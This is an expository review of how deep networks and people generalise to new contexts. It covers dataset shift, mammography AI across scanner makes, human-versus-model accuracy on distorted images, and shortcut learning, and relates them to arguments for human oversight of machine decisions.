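# How deep networks and people generalise to new contexts, and what the difference means for human oversight

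## What generalising to a new context means

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to give correct answers on cases it was not trained on. Often these cases are similar to the training examples, such as more photographs from the same website. Sometimes they differ systematically, for example because the camera or the weather has changed, and the system then has to generalise to a new context. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition since 2012, have often failed to do this on pictures in which people still recognised the objects. One argument for keeping people involved in machine decisions starts from this difference.

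### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a category. A deep network does this through a long series of simple calculations that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with mostly random weights and a set of images that people have labelled. For each image, the network scores every category, a formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the images, the network classifies most of them correctly. ImageNet, the usual training set of the 2010s, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

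A network could in principle do well on those images by storing them, so researchers hold some labelled images back and test on these. The reasoning behind the test is statistical. Write D for the training distribution, meaning the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The quantity of interest is the error rate over all of D:

L(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), for a random pair (x, y) from D

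Here f is the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Nobody can check every image in D, so the error rate on the held-out sample is used to estimate L(f). This estimate works well, but only for D. If all the photographs came from one website and the same annotators labelled them, the held-out images share the training images' quirks, and relying on those quirks doesn't raise a network's test error.

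A very small change in how data are collected can be enough to leave D. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, with photographs from the same site (Flickr) and a similar period, labelled by crowd workers who had the same instructions. Every classifier they tried did worse on the 10,000 new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain about one point of that. Years of tuning against the old test set would not explain the rest, because the later, more accurate models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. The rest seems to have arisen from a difference in which candidate photographs annotators accepted or rejected, since the old accuracies came back almost exactly when the team kept only the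 easiest candidates. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test was a fair guide to which classifier was better but a poor guide to how often any of them would be right.

Image collections also carry marks of where they came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large, varied collections a picture belonged to, a task Torralba and Efros proposed in 2011. The network was right on 84.7% of pictures outside its training set, compared with 33% for guessing. An object classifier need not use such marks, but one that does can still score well on held-out pictures from the same source.

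### Out of distribution

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it is unlike the model's training distribution in some stated respect, so the same image can be OOD for one model and ordinary for another. ImageNet-C, a 2019 test that applies noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs, was OOD for networks trained only on clean images. It is no longer OOD for networks trained on LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, because the web contains many blurred and badly compressed pictures (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *LAION-C*).

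Their own replacement test relies on covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y the correct answer. The images are different, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. A photograph of a dog with stickers all over it is still a photograph of a dog. By contrast, if a health service changed its definition of a suspicious finding, P(Y|X) itself would change, and both people and machines would need new instructions.

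An everyday example is a breast-screening clinic that buys a new scanner. The women and their tumours are the same, but the images differ in contrast, sharpness and noise. Real cases like this are only roughly covariate shift, because a scanner that shows less detail also changes how much an image can reveal. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of device. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the team flagged everything at 23 or above. This caught 67 of 74 cancers on the Siemens device, 19 of 21 on the GE device and 23 of 35 on the Philips device. An executive of the company behind the program had told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

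Part of the problem was that Philips mammograms scored lower overall, with a median of 3, against 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Lowering the threshold for Philips images raised the number of cancers caught to 27 of 35, still a worse rate than on the other two. With only 35 cancers, the figures are imprecise, and the company has not published details of the training set, so the obvious explanation (too few Philips images in training) remains a hypothesis, as Blum and colleagues say. The clinic's radiologists, working without the program, had caught 33 of the same 35, but the comparison is biased in their favour because most of the cancers are in the data because a radiologist found them.

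A software upgrade can change the context even when a clinic buys no new equipment. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which an upgrade to the image-processing software barely changed how the images looked but made a screening program recall several times as many women. Their audit of 498 British machines found seven models, most with four or more versions of the workstation software in use at once. They add that training sets for screening are always some years behind the machines, which keep changing, because a mammogram only counts as normal after a clear follow-up. Testing at several sites first does not fully protect against this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five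 National Health Service screening services, but that running it on live cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, revealed a shift that called for a new threshold.

People, like networks, perform worse in some contexts than in others, but not always in the same ones. In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), a study of 28,278 mammograms, higher X-ray exposure was associated with more false alarms from the combined AI models but made no clear difference to the radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast was associated with more false alarms from the radiologists but not from the AI.

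### Inductive bias

Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same. A classifier can still start to fail because many different rules give the same answers near the training examples but different answers elsewhere, and training doesn't determine which of those rules it learns.

The straight line y = x and the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 28. The three points don't favour either rule, so if a learner picks the line, the preference must come from the learner. A learner's inductive bias is everything in it, apart from its data, that makes it prefer one rule to another that fits the data equally well.

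Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows one way to build such a preference. The learner may use a polynomial of any degree, but its coefficients are penalised by the sum of γ^j · w_j², where w_j is the coefficient on the jth power. Because γ is greater than 1, coefficients on higher powers are penalised more heavily. For γ = 2, the line above has a penalty of 2 and the cubic has a penalty of 62. A learner choosing between those two takes the line, but it could still take the cubic if more data required it. Wilson calls this a soft bias, as opposed to a hard one that would forbid cubics altogether.

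A closer fit to the training data doesn't make up for a poor bias. In Vardi's *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a polynomial of degree 8 fits noisy points from a cubic better than one of degree 3, but does worse on new points. Vardi adds that deep networks tend to generalise well even without an explicit penalty in the loss, so some of their bias must come from elsewhere, such as the training algorithm. Whether a bias helps depends on what produced the data. If the three points above had come from the cubic, a preference for straight lines would have led to worse predictions.

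Network designs differ in the biases they build in. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears and to start by combining neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns from the data which patches to combine, so it has fewer built-in biases. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Any of these designs can be trained at web scale, which means on hundreds of millions of images or more, collected from the internet with little filtering.

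### What is new to a person

Researchers can search a network's training set. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and found many matching pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear meaning for people, because they have learned from a lifetime of varied experience that nobody controlled or recorded.

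Even the size of that experience is a guess. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tried to estimate it from hours awake and the rate at which the eyes move to a new spot, about 2.6 times a second in small children and 3.4 in adults. If every fixation counts as a new image, a young teenager has taken in some 779 million. But the view often barely changes between fixations, so they also tried one image per second, one per eight seconds and one per minute. The last gives only four or five million. The counts also don't measure what the images contain, and someone who has driven in fog and looked through wet windows has had some training in blur.

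Xu and colleagues propose to define novelty for people by difficulty. They score each distortion by how far it pulls human accuracy below the level on clean images:

Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted images − mean accuracy on clean images) / spread of accuracy on clean images

with all accuracies on a logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)). They applied this to 65 settings of various distortions. In 7 of them people did about as well as on clean images, and in 11 they did no better than guessing. The score is a sensible way to match conditions before comparing the errors of people and models. As a definition of novelty it has an awkward consequence, because difficulty and novelty can come apart (small print in a dim room is hard to read and entirely familiar), and because if "new to people" means "hard for people", it can never turn out that people cope well with what is new to them.

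So most comparisons only measure how well people do on images that are new to a given network. This is enough for some practical purposes. A driver who has experience of fog is useful to a machine that has not been trained on it, whether or not she generalises better. Such a comparison is not enough when a case is new to both the person and the machine, since a person who did well on earlier cases because she had seen similar ones no longer has that advantage.

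### People in the loop and people who watch

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in aviation the human is a user who has to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human provides responses that are used for further training. For oversight, the relevant meaning is that a person must approve, correct or take over some decisions before they take effect.

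Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a test for whether a person is in or on the loop of a decision process. The person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by itself but they can stop it or change the result. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps, with a computer that acts if the human approves just below one that acts unless the human vetoes in time. If the human falls asleep, the first computer does nothing and the second carries on. A mandatory signature counts as a gate however routine it has become, so being in the loop is no evidence that someone is paying attention.

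Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on the decision. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and neither for the emergency braking. Likewise, if screening software clears most mammograms itself and sends the rest to a radiologist who must decide, the radiologist is in the loop only for the ones it sends. Baum and Laux hold that the human oversight the European Union's AI Act requires is a form of being on the loop, and that it demands real preparedness to intervene as well as the right position. Some of that supervision happens after the decision, so a person who reviews the logs once a week can change only later decisions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good"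 Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become more common as systems act more on their own.

### The inference from novelty to oversight

The argument for human oversight is that people cope with unfamiliar contexts better than networks do, and machines in use will sooner or later meet such contexts, so people should handle those cases or at least check what the machine does with them. Huber and colleagues say that humans excel at recognising objects under unseen conditions, and *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* makes a similar claim about brains in general. However, Li and colleagues found that the best models now match or beat people on distorted images.

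Even if the premise about people is true, the conclusion follows only if somebody or something picks out the unfamiliar cases, or the person notices them unprompted. The person must also keep their advantage when working with the machine. In most of the experiments behind the premise, people see a picture and have nothing else to go on, whereas a person checking a machine's decision may already have its answer on the screen.

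## How people and networks compare on distorted images

Much of the evidence that people generalise better than networks comes from one type of laboratory experiment, which compares how accurately the two classify distorted photographs. People were far more accurate in 2018, but by 2025 the best models had a higher average accuracy than the people tested. Several choices in the procedure, described below, affect which group scores higher.

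### The laboratory procedure

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) set out a procedure that later studies have largely kept. ImageNet networks choose between 1,000 categories, many of which, such as individual dog breeds, are too specific for most people to name. The team therefore picked 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair, bottle and airplane, and matched each one to the ImageNet categories that belong to it.

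In each trial, a photograph appears in the centre of a screen for 200 milliseconds. A mask of random noise replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. The person then clicks on one of 16 icons. There is no icon for "don't know", so someone who recognises nothing has to guess, and has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of being right.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) describes the conditions in more detail. People sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a screen showing pictures less than 6 cm wide. They took an eye test, practised on 320 undistorted pictures and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The team tested a few people on many pictures each rather than hiring crowd workers online, because researchers cannot control the screen, viewing distance or timing when people take part at home.

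In the brain, signals travel forward from the eye through a series of visual areas, but many connections also run backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. Standard networks only compute forwards. The short display and the mask are meant to put people under a similar restriction, with the mask suppressing the brain's feedback as far as an experiment of this kind can.

Showing people an image for a fifth of a second and then masking it is sensible for comparing mechanisms, but it puts them at a disadvantage in a comparison of recognition accuracy because they have no time to move their eyes or think again. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. A radiologist reading a mammogram has much longer, so results from masked displays probably understate what a human overseer could do with the same image.

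The other choices don't all favour the same side. Broad categories help people, who don't need to know dog breeds they never learned, but they also remove many of the network's errors, since mistaking one terrier for another no longer counts. Most of the photographs come from ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet has already seen many pictures in the same style, and only the distortion is new. The forced choice hides uncertainty in both people and networks. A person who can't tell what an image shows still has to pick a category, and a wrong guess counts the same as a confident mistake.

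A network outputs 1,000 probabilities, which must also be converted into one of the experiment's 16 answers. Adding up the probabilities within each category favours categories with many members. Suppose a network gives 0.005 to each of 100 dog breeds and 0.1 to each of four kinds of bear. Adding gives 0.5 for dog and 0.4 for bear, so the answer is dog, whereas averaging gives 0.005 for dog and 0.1 for bear, so the answer is bear.

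The average is the better rule if the test has as many bears as dogs. In training, dogs came up 25 times as often as bears in this example, and the network's probabilities reflect that. If category C contains n ImageNet categories c, all equally common in training, then for an image x

P(x | C) = (1/n) Σ P(x | c) ∝ (1/n) Σ P(c | x)

When all 16 categories are equally common in the test, the category with the highest average is also the most probable. The main text of the 2018 paper describes the sum, but its appendix derives the average, which the later studies use.

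### 2018: people far ahead

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human trials on twelve image distortions, testing five or six people on most of them. Most distortions came in up to eight strengths, from barely visible to so strong that almost nothing of the image was left. They compared people's results with those of three convolutional networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

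People and networks did about equally well on images with the colours removed or swapped. People did better on every other distortion. The margin was small for low contrast and for two manipulations of the image's spatial frequencies. It was larger for blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, rotation, random noise and three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble an image locally.

As the images became more distorted, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while each network increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly every image. The team measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is 4 bits when all 16 answers are equally frequent and 0 when every answer is the same.

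To test whether these results arose because the networks could not handle noise, the team trained new networks from scratch, using the ResNet-50 design and the part of ImageNet that belongs to the 16 categories (about a fifth of it). Each network was trained on one type of distortion and beat people by a large margin on that type, so the design and the training method could cope with noise.

But training on one distortion helped only a little with some others and made performance worse on the rest. The clearest case involves two kinds of noise that look much alike to people: uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind was close to guessing on the other.

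To test whether a single distortion gave the networks too little variety to learn from, the team trained two more, for twice as long, on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight distortions it was trained on. On the noise it had not seen, accuracy was between 11% and 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. The networks seem to have learned eight separate skills and little general tolerance of distortion.

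The human side of this comparison is less complete. Geirhos and colleagues have no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. People also have a lifetime of experience with rain, dirt and bad reception, though not with eidolons. The team argues that this experience can't fully explain how well people recognise distorted images, because somebody who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise things through it. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

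### 2021: the best models catch up

Three years later, much of the same group repeated the twelve distortion tests with new participants and added five more: sketches, silhouettes, images reduced to their edges, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The 17 datasets contain 85,120 trials from 90 people. Geirhos and colleagues compared these people's responses with those of 52 models, of which 24 were standard convolutional networks and the rest were newer alternatives.

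The best models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge images, the shape-and-texture combinations, and blur.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* ranked 52 models by their average score across all 17 datasets, and only two ranked above people. They were Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with 300 million extra images, which scored 82.9%, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images, which scored 73.3%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, scored 70.8% and ranked just below people, so the human average must have been between 70.8% and 73.3%. A standard ResNet-50 scored 55.9%, so the gap found in 2018 remained for that kind of network.

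These averages leave out some conditions. The team dropped the easiest version of each distortion, because it tests very little, and every condition in which people scored below 20%, because comparing a model's errors with those of people who are guessing is pointless. The second exclusion may favour people in the accuracy comparison, because it removes images in which a network could still recognise something.

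The 52 models differed in their training objective, their architecture and the amount of data, and the team tried to separate the three.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, generalised about as badly as supervised ones. One family of them, SimCLR, did better on several distortions, but so did supervised networks whose training images had gone through the same cropping and colour changes, so the benefit came from altering the images rather than from the change of training objective. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network, lowered average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1% at its strongest. Rotating images by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

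CLIP's result was harder to explain. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, but a ResNet-50 trained with the same objective did very poorly on the distorted images. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the team also tested whether CLIP had benefited from better labels. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result, but it was no more robust than the ordinary one. The remaining explanation was some interaction between the objective and the transformer architecture.

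The evidence on architecture is mixed. A large vision transformer that the team lists as trained on ImageNet alone reached 70.6%, well above ResNet-152's 58.4%. A small transformer got 57.9%, no better than a good convolutional network. The main text reports a significant overall effect of transformers, but in the appendix this effect appears only in the regression that concerns which images a model gets wrong. The regression on accuracy shows no significant overall effect of transformers (p = 0.86), although the effect of architecture depends on the amount of data (p = 0.02).

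The amount of training data had by far the clearest effect (p < 0.00000001), but the regression only distinguished "ImageNet" from "more than ImageNet", and the models with more data were often larger and newer too. Among three models with roughly the same ResNet-50 architecture, the one trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored 55.9%, one trained on 14 million scored 65.4%, and one trained on 940 million scored 67.7%. Most of the gain came with the first tenfold increase, though the three models also differed in how they were trained.

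### LAION-C: six artificial distortions

Web-scale training raises an obvious doubt about such results, since the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C with distortions so artificial that they should be rare even there (how far they succeeded is a separate question). There are six:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar colour.
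- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, slightly slanted strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

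The team gave each distortion five intensities, chosen so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be guessing at the strongest one. They applied every distortion at every intensity to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which gives about 131,000 images. About half of the categories, such as fish, fruit and snake, were not among the 16 used in 2018.

Nineteen students classified 600 images each, 11,400 in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. The description of the procedure mentions no mask. Adults make about three eye movements a second, so the students had time for about eight looks at each image. The complaint that people got only a glance therefore applies less here, if at all. The students practised on other distortions so that they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test beforehand.

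The team tested 58 vision models on the whole set, and two general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. Li and colleagues list results by distortion for 18 models, including EVA-02, a large vision transformer. "Highest model" means the highest of these 18.

| Distortion | Highest model | EVA-02 | Best person | Average person |
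|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Mean of the six | 70.5 | 66.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person and slightly below the best. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. People still have the large lead they had in 2018 over models of that generation.

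### Have models overtaken people?

Li and colleagues describe their results as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. They compared the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, which may look unfair because the larger group has more chances to produce an exceptional score.

The selection probably inflates the human scores at least as much as the models'. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people, and the mean in the bottom row combines the scores of several individuals. Each score is also based on only 300 images. At 55% accuracy, that gives a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the highest of six such scores is likely to be partly luck. The models were tested on thousands of images at each intensity, so luck affects their scores much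 less.

Using the best model as the standard also makes practical sense, because everyone can use it once somebody has found it, whereas a hospital can't staff every shift with its best reader. The fairest simple comparison is therefore one fixed model against the average person. EVA-02 is ahead on all six distortions, although its lead on Mosaic is under 3 points and could be due to chance.

EVA-02's lead over the average person depends heavily on the distortion. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, which break up outlines and textures, EVA-02 averages 63.3%, the average person 55.1% and the best person 64.0%. On the other three, which leave images partly covered or unevenly lit, EVA-02 averages 70.2% and the average person 38.8%, so most of the overall difference comes from these. On the strongest version of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

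No choice of distortions for such an average is neutral. A benchmark with five kinds of broken outline and one kind of sticker would have produced nearly a tie. One with silhouettes and sketches might have favoured people, as those distortions did in 2021. "Models have overtaken people on distorted images" is therefore a fair summary of the results on these six distortions, but a poor basis for predicting how models and people would compare on another.

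Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on covered images partly by using whatever background is still visible. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%. If a few patches of open water remain, "boat" is a good guess even when no part of the boat can be seen. That guess counts as correct in the experiment, and people were free to reason the same way, but it isn't recognition of the object and would fail for a boat on a trailer. The team did not test how much of the models' lead comes from the background.

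The figures for these two distortions also contain an unexplained inconsistency. One vision transformer scores 64.4% on Geometric Shapes and 24.6% on Stickers in the overall results, but its results by intensity average about 12% and 45%. The figures for the other distortions agree. The inconsistency could be a mix-up in one of the tables, and it doesn't directly affect EVA-02, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the lead.

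The team also trained that vision transformer further on about 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, far above any person's. The distorted images therefore contain much more usable information than people, or models without this training, extract. As in the 2018 experiment, a network trained on the exact distortion easily outperforms people, but the best models now do respectably even without such training.

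All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations behind the systems of 2026, so the narrow human leads in the table may no longer exist.

### Measuring difficulty by human performance

Averages like these also do not show how hard each condition was. An intensity of 3 on one distortion is not comparable to an intensity of 3 on another, because the levels are just software settings. Xu and colleagues propose replacing them with a single scale based on human accuracy. Their scale has problems as a definition of novelty but is useful for measuring difficulty.

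Their score is an effect size called Glass's Δ. It is the change in people's mean accuracy from undistorted to distorted images, measured on the logit scale and divided by the spread on undistorted images. The logit scale stretches out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise bunch together. Dividing by the spread on undistorted images keeps the unit the same for every distortion. If the formula used each distortion's own spread, a distortion on which people differed a lot would get a milder score for the same loss of accuracy.

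On undistorted images the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If four people all score 60% on blurred images, their mean logit is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and Δ = (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −6.2. If all four are guessing, with an accuracy of 6.25%, their mean logit is −2.71 and Δ is about −17.3.

The team calculated Δ for conditions from 14 of the 17 datasets of 2021. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the scores as coming from several overlapping bell curves and estimates where each curve lies. Four curves fitted best, and the team named the resulting groups:

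- Reference: images with no distortion or so little that people do about as well as usual.
- Near-OOD: a moderate loss of accuracy.
- Far-OOD: a severe loss, though people still do better than guessing.
- Extreme-OOD: people are at chance.

On this scale, images that look very different can be about equally hard, such as those with one setting of an eidolon distortion, one of blur and one of the fine-detail filter. The scale also lets researchers compare the accuracy of people and models on separate groups of images. In the reference group, most of the 31 models that Xu and colleagues tested were more accurate than people, but people often did better on images with far-OOD blur. Human accuracy also varied less across types of distortion, while models did very well on some and very poorly on others. Such poor accuracy on some distortions is a serious problem for somebody deciding when to rely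 on a model, even if the model's average is higher than people's.

The scale is based on only four people per condition, and its far-OOD group is loosely defined because few conditions fall into it. The human data also come from the 200-millisecond display with a mask, so a Δ of −6 describes how hard an image is at a glance. With a longer look, many images would presumably become easier and move towards the reference group.

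Even so, grouping by difficulty helps with the choice of whether to include the hardest conditions, which earlier studies made in opposite ways. The 2021 averages leave out conditions in which people scored below 20%, while LAION-C averages over all five intensities, including some at which people may have been guessing. Where people are guessing, a model can hardly do worse, and it gains if it picks up any signal. Including those conditions therefore tends to favour models, but leaving them out hides something models can do. Reporting the groups separately is more informative. The extreme group also matters for oversight, because if people can only guess at an image, passing it to a person achieves nothing, however badly the model does.

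## Why networks rely on cues that fail elsewhere

A network that labels an image "boat" because it has detected water is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other contexts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that shortcuts underlie many failures of deep networks. It also points to related findings in comparative psychology and education, so shortcuts may be common to all learners, including people.

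### How training produces a shortcut

In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), recognition software identified cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misnamed them on beaches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a network labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of cows, 95% of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them on sand. A rule that uses only the background will classify 95% of these pictures correctly, and it will do just as well on held-out pictures from the same source. If animal and background are unrelated in a new set of pictures, the rule will be right 50% of the time. If the pairing is reversed, with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it will be right 5% of the time.

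Training rewards this rule because the loss depends only on the network's scores and the correct label, so it doesn't distinguish the animal from its usual background. The usual loss for one picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Guessing (p = 0.5) gives a loss of 0.69 per picture. A network that has learned only the background, and gives 95% to the animal that usually goes with it, has an average loss of 0.20. Learning only the grass and sand therefore removes more than 70% of the loss from guessing.

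Learning the background first weakens the signal for learning the animal, even though recognising the animal would bring the loss close to zero. The correction each picture makes to the weights depends on the gap between p and 1. At the start the gap is 0.5 for every picture, or 500 in total. Once the network has learned the background, the gap is 0.05 for 950 pictures and 0.95 for the 50 exceptions, or 95 in total. Half of that total comes from the exceptions, and a large network can remove that half by memorising those 50 pictures.

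Which cue comes first depends on how strong and how reliable each one is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified network. The misleading cue grows faster at the start of training if and only if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s is the strength of the misleading cue, β_c the strength of the real one, and α the share of examples in which the two agree. With α = 0.95, the background comes first if its signal is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as strong as the animal's. If the two were equally strong, the animal would come first, because it is never wrong. That is a low bar for the background, which fills most of the picture and differs in plain colour, whereas a cow can face any direction.

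Experiments and a proof both suggest that networks favour cues that are easy to extract. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, with 90% of the low digits coloured red and 90% of the high ones green. Colour accounted for most of the variation between images, and the networks learned it first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) proved that a small network with one nonlinear layer must favour easily extracted cues, even over cues that predict better, while a linear network need not. Real networks are far larger, but the same paper found that vision networks in practical use also rely on surrounding cues more than the cues' predictive value justifies.

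*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference by comparing learning to compressing a file. In this theory, a network favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting those needed to write the rule down and those needed to correct its mistakes. For the 1,000 animal pictures, correcting the background rule takes about 286 bits, so the animal rule has the lower total only if it takes less than 286 extra bits to describe. With 10,000 pictures, that limit is ten times as large. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex rule, though not if every cow stands on grass, because the background rule then needs no corrections. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated but unreliable cue. Marty and colleagues found the predicted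 sequence of cues on a partly artificial benchmark.

### Equal test scores, different models

If every cow in the training set stood on grass, a network that had learned to recognise cows and one that had learned to recognise grass would get the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on data from other distributions.

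To show this, they trained the ResNet-50 design on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. They also tested the models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two of the 50 models gave different answers for 51% of these photographs, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. For a larger model first trained on a much bigger image collection, the figures were 25% and 6%.

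Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The probabilities given by two of the copies were about equally reliable for four familiar cameras, but one copy's were much more reliable than the other's for the new camera. A clinic that tested its copy only with the familiar cameras could not have known whether it had the more or the less reliable one.

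Retraining a model several times and comparing the copies on new data is a useful check, but it doesn't catch every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks are informative because the doctor may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so the best possible predictor on that data would use them too. Every retrained copy would probably learn the same shortcut, so their predictions would agree.

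### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what networks rely on comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They tested four networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used software that transfers artistic style to make 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks had classified correctly.

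Ten people classified the images under the laboratory procedure of the distortion experiments, except that the instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The measure, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and it ignores every answer that matches neither. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

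The bias towards texture apparently came from the training data. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. Ordinary ImageNet photographs had not required networks to use shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of them, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. The network trained on repainted images was also more accurate under most distortions, except blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets together recovered most of the loss.

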